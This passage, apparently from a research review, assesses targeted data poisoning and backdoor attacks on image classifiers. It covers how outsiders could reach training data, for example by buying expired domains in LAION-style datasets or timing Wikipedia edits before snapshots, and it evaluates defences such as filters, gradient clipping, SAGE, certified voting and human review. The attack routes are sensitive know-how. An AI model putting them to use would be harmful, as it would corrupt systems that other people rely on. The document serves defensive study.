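| Targeted, clean-label | One chosen image | 1%: 79% average success on CIFAR-10 airplanes | The target image and, for high success, the network design | Hardly | Partial: 47% success on the highest-EPA airplanes, 94% on the lowest |
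| Edge-case backdoor | A rare kind of input | One malicious client in each round of ten: 90% success without a defence | Examples of the rare kind and control of labels | Hardly | High: the inputs must be rare in the clean data |
| Trigger backdoor, labels changed | Any input with the trigger | 1%: 88% success with random carriers, 92% with selected ones | Control of labels, and of the input at test time | Hardly | None for the inputs, little for the carriers |
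| Trigger backdoor, clean-label | Any input with the trigger | 0.5%: 31% success with random carriers, 90% with hard ones | Images of one class, and control of the input at test time | Hardly, if it works as intended | None for the inputs, sometimes strong for the carriers |

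## Could an attacker reach a deployed system this way?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get them there from outside, the victim has to train on them, and the resulting error has to benefit the attacker.

### What the attack requires

A targeted attack has five requirements, and some of them are easier to meet if the attacker can choose any target he likes.

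| Requirement | Does a free choice of target help? |
|---|---|
| Enough poison images in the training set | Yes, because easy targets need fewer |
| Knowledge of the victim's network, or a good substitute for it | Perhaps a little |
| The target image before the victim trains | Yes, if the attacker can later submit the same file |
| A victim who trains on the poisons and uses the resulting model | No |
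| A benefit from a single error | No, and this limits the choice |

Xu and colleagues' tests suggest that an attacker who picks an easy target may need only about a fiftieth as many poisons, but he still needs some access to the training data.

In those tests, the attacker was assumed to know the network's design. Success rates usually fall steeply when he doesn't, and the tests don't show whether easy targets would still be easy. To find the easy targets, he also needs his own network, trained on similar data.

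If a developer never retrains the model, the attack fails whichever image the attacker targets. The attacker also has to benefit from the misclassification, which rules out most images. An airplane image that a model will readily classify as a frog is useless to the attacker unless someone acts on the mistake.

### How open are training sets?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% reported that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% reported that the data was public.

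But closed training data can still come from the open web. Among the participants with closed training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from them. The survey can't show how carefully these companies check public data before using it.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate what attackers can do. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, which was rarely possible in the companies surveyed. This criticism applies mainly to indiscriminate attacks, since most of the targeted attacks described above poisoned 1% or less of the training data.

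About half of the survey's participants fine-tuned models made by someone else, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess the victim's network if the original model is public. About half reported that outsiders couldn't submit inputs to their model, in which case an attacker has to wait for the target to turn up.

### Buying part of a web dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes when the list is already years old. If a website's domain name has expired by then, a new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses.

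*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have controlled in this way. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in some of them.

| Dataset | Released | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Approximate number of images |
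|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, captioned images | 2022 | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-400M, captioned images | 2021 | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| CC-3M, captioned images | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub, faces | 2014 | 0.61% | 600 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains. New ones are vulnerable too, because compiling a dataset takes so long that some domains expire before its release. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

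Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains for each dataset to count the people still downloading it. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested such an attack on a copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, the researchers picked a wrong class, such as "apple", and found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and whose images were hosted on domains for sale. They replaced those images with copies of the target, which changed 0.00025% of the dataset per attack. A CLIP model trained on the result assigned six of the ten targets to the chosen wrong class. With ten targets and one trained model, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

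This attack avoids the main weakness of the clean-label attacks. Because the poisons are copies of the target with a wrong caption, the attacker doesn't have to calculate pixel changes or know anything about the victim's network. He can choose which captions to use, but he can't write them. A person would see at once that the picture doesn't match its caption, but nobody looks through 400 million pictures. The targets only had to be images that a model wouldn't normally misclassify, and didn't have to be ambiguous or rare.

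### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these codes and discard any image that fails.

The check stops replacement completely, but it can also reject many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A developer who uses the check is left with a third of the original dataset, so some will leave it off.

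When Carlini and colleagues submitted the paper to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protections are missing almost everywhere, and that three more datasets had come out without hashes since they first released the paper. Their reply convincingly describes practice in 2023, but the reviewers were right that the weakness lies in how people distribute datasets and that a known technique can fix it.

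Hashes also can't help if the image was already malicious when the maintainer first recorded its hash. In a related attack on Wikipedia, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, so the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, though they made no edits and expect blocks and rate limits to keep a real attack below that. This mainly threatens text datasets, but some image datasets also take pictures from Wikipedia.

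### Getting into the search results

Smaller datasets often begin with an image search. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 results (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog").

In a dataset of ten equal classes built this way, 14 dog pictures would be 1.4% of the total, more than many targeted attacks use. With 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class would be only 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the share used in Geiping and colleagues' attack on ImageNet.

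Schwarzschild and colleagues did not try to place any images, so their counts show how much the most prominent websites could contribute. An outsider would first have to get their own images that high in the results, or onto a website that already ranks there.

### Adding images or altering them

Koh and Liang altered photographs that were already in the victim's training set. The attacker could also do this in the 2021 benchmark and in gradient matching. In practice, an employee with access to the files could alter them, and so could a hacker who broke into the company's storage. Most outsiders can only add images, for example by uploading them to a site that a developer might scrape. They can't be sure that the developer will collect the images, and they can't control how anyone labels them.

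An outsider who buys an expired domain can replace only the images on that domain. This seriously limits any attack that needs a particular training image. If a photograph like Koh and Liang's picture of a dog and a fish were in LAION-400M, the chance that its domain had expired would be about 0.7%. An attacker who wanted to remove the one training image that supports a rare target would face the same odds. But an attacker who only needs some ambiguous image in the training set can make one and add it.

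Adding an image can be nearly as effective as altering one, at least when the victim trains only the last layer. By the influence formula, altering a training image $z$ into $z'$ moves the weights in proportion to the difference between two gradients, while adding $z'$ involves only one:

$$\text{altering: } \nabla_w \ell(z', w_*) - \nabla_w \ell(z, w_*), \qquad \text{adding: } \nabla_w \ell(z', w_*).$$

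If the model classifies $z$ with 99% confidence, the gradient of $z$ contains the factor $1-p = 0.01$, so leaving the original in place makes little difference. For the dog-and-fish photograph, at 77% confidence, the factor is 0.23 and the original matters more. This argument doesn't apply to networks trained from scratch, where Xu and colleagues think altering is easier.

### Face recognition at a gate

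Suppose an intruder wants the camera at a company's gate to misidentify him as an employee. One misclassified image would open the gate, so he has more to gain from a single error than most attackers do, but the other requirements are hard to meet.

An attacker might reach the training data through a public collection of faces. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.17% to 0.61% of each of the three face datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. Two of these had hashes, but few of the popular download scripts checked them. However, all three datasets date from 2015 or earlier, and a company that sells gates may use private data instead.

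The labels are a bigger problem for the attacker because he can't change them. Each picture in these datasets is labeled with the name of one person, usually a celebrity. The employee he wants to impersonate is probably not in the dataset, so he can't put his own face under that employee's name. He would have to make the network compute similar features for his face and the employee's, which is a different goal from the attacks tested above.

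Many gates compare a new picture with stored photographs of the staff, so they can add an employee without retraining, and the network may stay the same for years. The camera takes a new picture each time, and a new view of the target weakens the attack considerably. The target has to be the intruder's own face, although he may be able to choose which employee to impersonate. If the attack fails, the camera will still have taken his picture.

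### A content filter

A website that blocks forbidden pictures is a more promising target. It may train its filter on public data or on its users' uploads, and anyone can submit an image and see whether the site accepts it. An attacker can often choose among many forbidden pictures and upload the exact file he prepared. He gains little from getting one picture through, unless he can post it repeatedly before a moderator notices.

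But an attacker who controls the file can usually edit the picture until the filter accepts it, which is simpler because he doesn't have to wait for anyone to retrain the filter. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who can't edit the target, such as a government that wants websites to block a harmless photograph of a protest. The photograph is public, so the government knows it in advance, and other people will upload it.

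Carlini and colleagues tested something close to this. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that uses a CLIP model to detect sexual content. They replaced 1,000 images that had "unsafe" captions with copies of a harmless picture, did the same for nine other harmless pictures, and retrained the CLIP model. The filter then blocked nine of the ten harmless pictures. They did not test whether poisoning could make the filter accept forbidden pictures.

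The would-be censor can therefore meet most of the requirements at once. He still needs the filter's developer to train a new model on data downloaded after the images were replaced, or to adopt a model that someone else has trained on such data. People who share the photograph may also crop or compress it, and the experiment didn't test altered copies.

### A medical image classifier

A classifier that looks for tumours in scans normally learns from hospital archives, which outsiders can't add to. The most likely attackers are those with legitimate access, such as an employee or a hospital that contributes to a shared dataset. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* argues that systems used by hospitals are attractive targets because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks. A poisoned scan does have more influence in a small dataset,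 where a rare disease may have only a few clean scans to counteract it, but a narrow dataset can also be harder for an attacker to add to.

An attacker who wants to harm a particular patient faces another obstacle, because he needs a scan that the hospital may not take until after the model is trained. An older scan of the same patient would help only if the attack still works on the new one, and he can't switch to an easier patient without giving up his goal.

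A fraudster who wants a false diagnosis for an insurance claim has more freedom because he can choose which scan to submit. But if the insurer accepts any file he sends, he can submit a sick person's scan without poisoning anything. In a hospital, a doctor will usually look at the scan too, so one wrong output may not lead to a wrong diagnosis. The harm could be severe if the doctor trusts the model, but the attacker would be relying on the doctor to miss the error.

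### Incidents and demonstrations

The success rates for attacks on atypical images all come from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a model of their own, rather than from incidents, which are attacks on systems that other people use. Carlini and colleagues' work on LAION-400M was also a demonstration.

People have tried to influence AI systems through their data. TechRadar reports that some artists run their pictures through Nightshade before posting them online. This deliberately poisons real web data, but the artists aren't trying to get one chosen photograph misclassified. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network has tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda, and later research found popular chatbots citing its sites. That case involves text, and a chatbot that searches the web can cite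 a page it never trained on.

No targeted poisoning attack on a deployed image classifier seems to have been publicly documented, but the records are too poor to rule one out. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues could gather only 32 AI security incidents of any kind, and they complain that the reports leave out crucial details about the company and the system. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it covers every sort of alleged harm from AI, so its size doesn't show how common poisoning is.

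Surveys of companies suggest that poisoning does occur. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems, and the group's 2023 paper mentions earlier reports of poisoning in practice. This isn't evidence of targeted attacks on images, since poisoning can also mean fake reviews or mislabelled spam.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), the FBI and other US and allied agencies published guidance that lists maliciously modified data as one of three significant risks to the data behind AI systems. The copy published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. These agencies have good reason to warn about attacks before they happen, so the guidance isn't evidence that poisoning attacks are common.

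The lack of reported cases is weak evidence against targeted attacks in particular, because a single error is easy to miss. A filter that is 95% accurate and checks a million pictures a day makes 50,000 mistakes daily, and one more is unlikely to prompt an investigation. Even a victim who noticed the error might not recognise it as an attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that most security engineers couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems.

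If victims discovered and published 1% of targeted attacks, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no reports after 300 attacks ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). If they discovered and published half, the chance would be only 3% after five attacks ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). The absence of reports is therefore better evidence against attacks that victims are likely to notice, such as those that cause a large loss of accuracy or plant a backdoor that someone uses repeatedly.

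Carlini and colleagues searched for traces of an attack, which is more informative than a lack of reports. They looked for domains in CC-3M and LAION-400M whose owners and images had both changed. In CC-3M, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images and found nothing malicious. Large-scale poisoning through expired domains is therefore unlikely to have happened up to 2022, but the search could easily have missed an attacker who replaced a thousand images on a few small sites.

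Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Grosse and colleagues note that real attacks on AI systems don't currently need to be as complex as academic ones. Someone who can get past a filter by cropping a picture has no reason to poison its training data and wait months for the developer to retrain it.

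## Can defences stop the attacks without losing rare images?

A developer who has to use untrusted images can try to remove the poisoned images before training, or train so that a few bad images have less effect on the model. Both approaches can also remove legitimate but unusual images or reduce their effect.

### Removing outliers

Poisons often lie far from clean data, so the obvious filter measures what is normal for each class and discards whatever lies far from it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such rules. If $\mu_y$ is the average of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class, the defender keeps an example $x$ with label $y$ only if

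$$\|x - \mu_y\| \le r_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|(x - \mu_y)^\top(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})\big| \le s_y .$$

The first rule limits the distance from the class average in any direction. The second limits it only along the line between the two classes, where a shift moves the decision boundary most. The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$.

Steinhardt and colleagues then calculated how much damage any indiscriminate attack could do to a linear classifier behind this filter. They first gave the defender the true class averages, which no real defender has. On handwritten 1s and 7s and on the dog and fish task, none of the attacks they tried pushed the error rate above 4%, even with 30 poisons for every 100 clean examples. On film reviews, just 3 poisons for every 100 clean examples raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews have about 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant,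 so a poison can do a lot of harm while staying within the filter's limits.

A real defender has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poisons. An attacker with a 30% budget could shift these averages enough to get harmful poisons accepted, which raised the error rate to 40% for the digits and 22% for dogs and fish. Few attackers control that much data, but smaller budgets can also work. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. With 3% poisons, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for spam detection, from 12% to 29% for film reviews and from 1% to 8% for dogs and fish, but hardly changed for the digits.

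The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, so they are worth having against a careless attacker. But these results concern average accuracy, and limiting average damage does not protect any particular image.

### What removal costs rare images

Suppose a filter discards the 5% of each class furthest from the class average. From 900 dog photographs, it discards 45. Those 45 may include the only ten greyhound photographs, which are nearly identical, and the classifier then has to recognise greyhounds without having trained on any.

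One of the five filters instead measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Each of the ten greyhounds has nine close neighbours, so this filter would keep them all. But it would also keep ten similar poisons, and Koh and colleagues got past it by placing their poisons close together. Distances alone can't show whether a small, tight group of unusual images is a rare breed or an attack.

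The guarantees of Steinhardt and colleagues assume that unusual clean examples have little effect on the model, so losing them does no harm. That may be reasonable for the average error of a linear classifier, but it is doubtful for rare images in a deep network, because the network may need to memorise a single rare image to classify others like it.

Filtering could help an attacker. Koh and colleagues mention, without testing it, that an attacker could place poisons so that the defender throws out particularly useful clean examples. A badly designed filter might delete the one training image that supports a rare target, which an outsider normally can't do directly.

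Wang and colleagues observed this kind of loss when they tested Krum, which rejected every update from the honest clients who had correctly labelled Southwest planes. Most tests of filters would miss such a loss because they report only accuracy on the whole test set.

### Limiting the pull of each image

A defender can limit how much any image affects training rather than remove images. Augmentation does this indirectly, because the network seldom trains on the exact pixels the attacker prepared. But ordinary cropping and flipping did little against gradient matching when Geiping and colleagues designed the poisons to withstand cropping. Stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of training images, should disturb the poisons more. An attacker who expects it can design poisons to withstand it too, though perhaps less successfully.

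A more direct method is to clip the gradients. For a batch of $B$ images with gradients $g_i$, the training step uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \text{random noise}\right).$$

No image can contribute a gradient longer than $C$, and the noise helps hide its remaining contribution. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) argues for controlling gradients because outlier filters often miss the inconspicuous poisoned images used in targeted attacks. Two images with similar features can have very different gradients, so an image that passes a filter may still change the weights a lot.

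Clipping affects ambiguous images most. In logistic regression with features of length 1, an image's gradient has length $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the image's label. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of $C = 0.1$ leaves an image at 99% confidence with its full gradient of 0.01, but reduces the gradient of an image at 50% from 0.5 to 0.1. The ambiguous image then has no more influence on the model's update than an image at 90%, so an attacker gains much less by choosing an ambiguous photograph to alter.

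The same cap applies to clean images. If the model gives the correct label of an unusual seaplane only 5% probability, clipping cuts the photograph's gradient from 0.95 to 0.1. The model then learns the photograph much more slowly, and may never learn it if the gradients from more common airplanes point the other way. Clipping limits a gradient's length but not its direction, so the small gradients of 500 poisons can still add up if they all point the same way. Adding noise also lowered ordinary accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests.

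### Filters for targeted poisons

Targeted poisons may look normal but still have unusual features inside a network. Cinà and colleagues describe filters that look for these outliers. Deep k-NN, for example, compares each training image with the images whose features are most similar, and removes it if its label differs from the most common label among them. If a poisoned frog image has features like an airplane's, most of those similar images will be airplanes, so the filter should remove it, but it may also remove a genuine frog in an odd pose.

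EPIC instead repeatedly drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Han and colleagues compared both filters with their own method, SAGE, which needs a few images already confirmed to be clean or poisoned. A separate network, trained on other data, measures how similar each training image is to the confirmed ones. For each training image, SAGE then averages the values of the confirmed images (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), giving much more weight to the more similar ones. It removes any training image whose average is 0.5 or more.

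The CIFAR-10 experiments used two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. The table shows the results for gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisons and each pixel change capped at 16/255.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
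| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE appears to be the clear winner in the table, but removing images doesn't seem to explain Deep k-NN's results. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons and 186 clean images, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy fell by almost five points. When Feldman and Zhang removed up to 1,015 of the most influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. If the defended networks also trained differently from the undefended ones, that would explain both of Deep k-NN's results, and the table would overstate the protection and the loss of accuracy from all three filters.

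EPIC's result is also odd, because it removed 41% of the clean images but only 12% of the poisons, which is worse than picking images at random. The number of poisons found is better evidence that SAGE works than the 5% attack success rate. That rate is one success in 20 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 25%. SAGE found 480 of the 500 poisons, which should weaken almost any attack, and removed fewer than 1% of the clean images.

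The backdoor tests are easier to compare because Han and colleagues trained every network in the same way. SAGE cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 27%, with no loss of accuracy, when the trigger was a small patch added to unusual images chosen by Nguyen and colleagues' method. A filter that clusters the network's internal features left the success rate at 89%. Another filter, FLARE, cut it to 7%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 55%. SAGE was less effective against a faint overlay trigger, which still worked 46% of the time.

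SAGE depends on someone finding the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that kept their correct labels. If inspectors notice 14% of the poisons and 1% of the images are poisoned, they have to check about 700 images for each poison they find. At the ImageNet attack's poisoning rate of 0.05%, they would have to check about 14,000. An attacker might also get past SAGE by making the poisons less alike, which the paper leaves for future work.

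None of these results are reported separately for rare and common images, but one experiment with SAGE suggests which clean images would be lost. When the confirmed clean images were a random sample instead of two from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before. If the sample includes no image from a class, SAGE has no confirmed example to help it identify the clean images in that class. A rare kind of image within a class may have the same problem, since two confirmed images of dogs are unlikely to include a greyhound.

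### Letting many models vote

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a stated size. In a method that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each image is assigned to a part without regard to the other images, so an added poisoned image can affect only one model and change only one vote.

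Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, give the formula for changed labels, which also affect one model each. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is certain to survive

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisons, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

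Suppose 100 models vote on two photographs of airplanes. For the first, "airplane" wins by 60 votes to 40. Ten changed votes would make it 50 to 50, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive nine or ten added poison images, depending on how ties are broken. For the second, "airplane" wins by 95 to 5, and the prediction survives 44 or 45. If the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones, each alteration can remove an image from one part of the training data and put a different one in another. That can change two votes, which roughly halves both guarantees.

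The first photograph has the weaker guarantee because the models disagree about it. Models trained on different data disagree most about ambiguous images. A photograph whose classification depends on one training image also does badly, because only one of the 100 models trains on that image.

Splitting the data also makes rare images harder to classify correctly, even when nobody attacks. With 100 parts, the ten greyhounds can reach at most ten models. If greyhounds look enough like some other animal, the 90 or more models that never saw one will outvote the rest. The vote may be 90 to 10 for the wrong class, in which case the defence gives a strong guarantee that poisoning won't change the wrong answer.

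Fewer parts would help, because if the greyhounds are spread at random over ten parts, six or seven of the ten models will have trained on at least one. But under the formula, even a unanimous vote of ten is then guaranteed to withstand only four or five poisons. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on this by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. With this method on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee for correctly classified images was 219 changed labels with ten models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models.

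That makes the trade-off between protection and keeping rare images less severe, but the calculation covers only attacks that change labels, and it treats the networks as infinitely wide. It also relies on features learned from the unlabelled images and assumes that no attacker has altered them, which is what a clean-label attacker does.

### Guarantees for single images

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee for each test image without splitting the data. They imagine training the same classifier over and over, each time flipping every label at random with probability $q$. If a share $p$ of these classifiers would choose the winning class, the prediction is certain to survive $r$ malicious label changes as long as

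$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)} .$$

They don't have to train all these classifiers, because for a linear classifier on fixed features they can calculate a safe lower limit for $p$. With $q = 0.4$, the formula gives:

| Share of votes for the winner, $p$ | Label changes survived |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 95% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 34 |

If an isolated image's classification depends on one training label, random flips will change that label 40% of the time, so $p$ can't be much above 60% and the guarantee is zero.

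On the dog and fish task, Rosenfeld and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 81.3% of the test photographs against 23 changed labels. They found that changing 23 or fewer labels could alter an undefended classifier's prediction on over 99% of the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 50% of test images at 175 changed labels, and by 427 it covered no more than guessing would get right. The guarantees therefore differ greatly between images in the same test set. The conclusion that ambiguous or isolated images have the weakest guarantees comes from the formula, not from inspecting the photographs.

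A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an attack would work, because the formula assumes the worst case and is conservative even then. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that an exact calculation certifies about twice as many changed labels. The defence also lowers accuracy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it classified 94.5% correctly, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their guarantee extends to clean-label attacks, because giving a dog photograph the features of a fish is like labelling a fish "dog". This is partly right, but the guarantee only compares the model with one trained on the same altered photographs under labels that match their features. A defender would want to know how the model compares with one trained on the original photographs.

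### Sending vulnerable images to human review

Xu and colleagues advise defenders to identify the most vulnerable test images in advance and protect them. An obvious way to protect them is to have a person check them. The test images in a benchmark are all available before training, but a deployed system receives its inputs one at a time, and the attacker's target may not arrive until months after the developer has finished looking for vulnerable images.

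The developer could keep the models from many training runs and use them to score each image as it arrives. But EPA requires the image's correct label. DPS, its label-free substitute, still requires clean training runs, and a developer who suspects poisoning can't be sure of having them.

Even a perfect EPA score would catch few of the targets. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the 5% of images with the lowest EPA, and 79% of the time on average. If reviewers checked that 5%, they would see only about $0.05 \times 0.94 / 0.79 \approx 6\%$ of the images on which an attack would succeed. Ranking images by EPA helps more when the attacker has fewer poisons, but for dogs attacked with 50 poisons, checking the lowest 5% would still catch at most about 12% of the images on which an attack would succeed, even if all the other dogs were as hard to attack as the highest-EPA ones.

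Votes with a guarantee are a better basis for review, because the defender can count them when the image arrives and the guarantee also covers poisons already in the training data. If 20 poisons can't change the poisoned system's answer, removing 20 poisons can't change it either, so clean training would have given the same answer. A defender worried about up to 20 poisons can accept the vote of 95 to 5 and send the vote of 60 to 40 to a person.

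The difficulty is the number of images that people would have to review. A defender who feared 23 changed labels on the dog and fish task might have to send up to 19% of photographs for review, and one who feared 175 on CIFAR-10 might have to send up to half. If a content filter checks a million pictures a day, reviewing 19% of them at ten seconds each would take over 500 hours of work a day. A clinic that classifies 50 scans a day could easily manage the review, and a doctor probably looks at those scans anyway.

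Developers can check some inputs in advance because they already know those inputs matter. For example, a website can keep a collection of widely shared harmless photographs and test whether each new version of its filter blocks any of them. That would be an easy defence against the government that wants a protest photograph blocked, provided the photograph is in the collection.

Review also causes delays for people whose inputs are unusual. If a bank's cheque reader sends every uncertain digit to a clerk, a customer who writes old-fashioned 7s will wait longer each time. That is still better than having the 7 read as a 1, but the bank has to keep paying the clerk.
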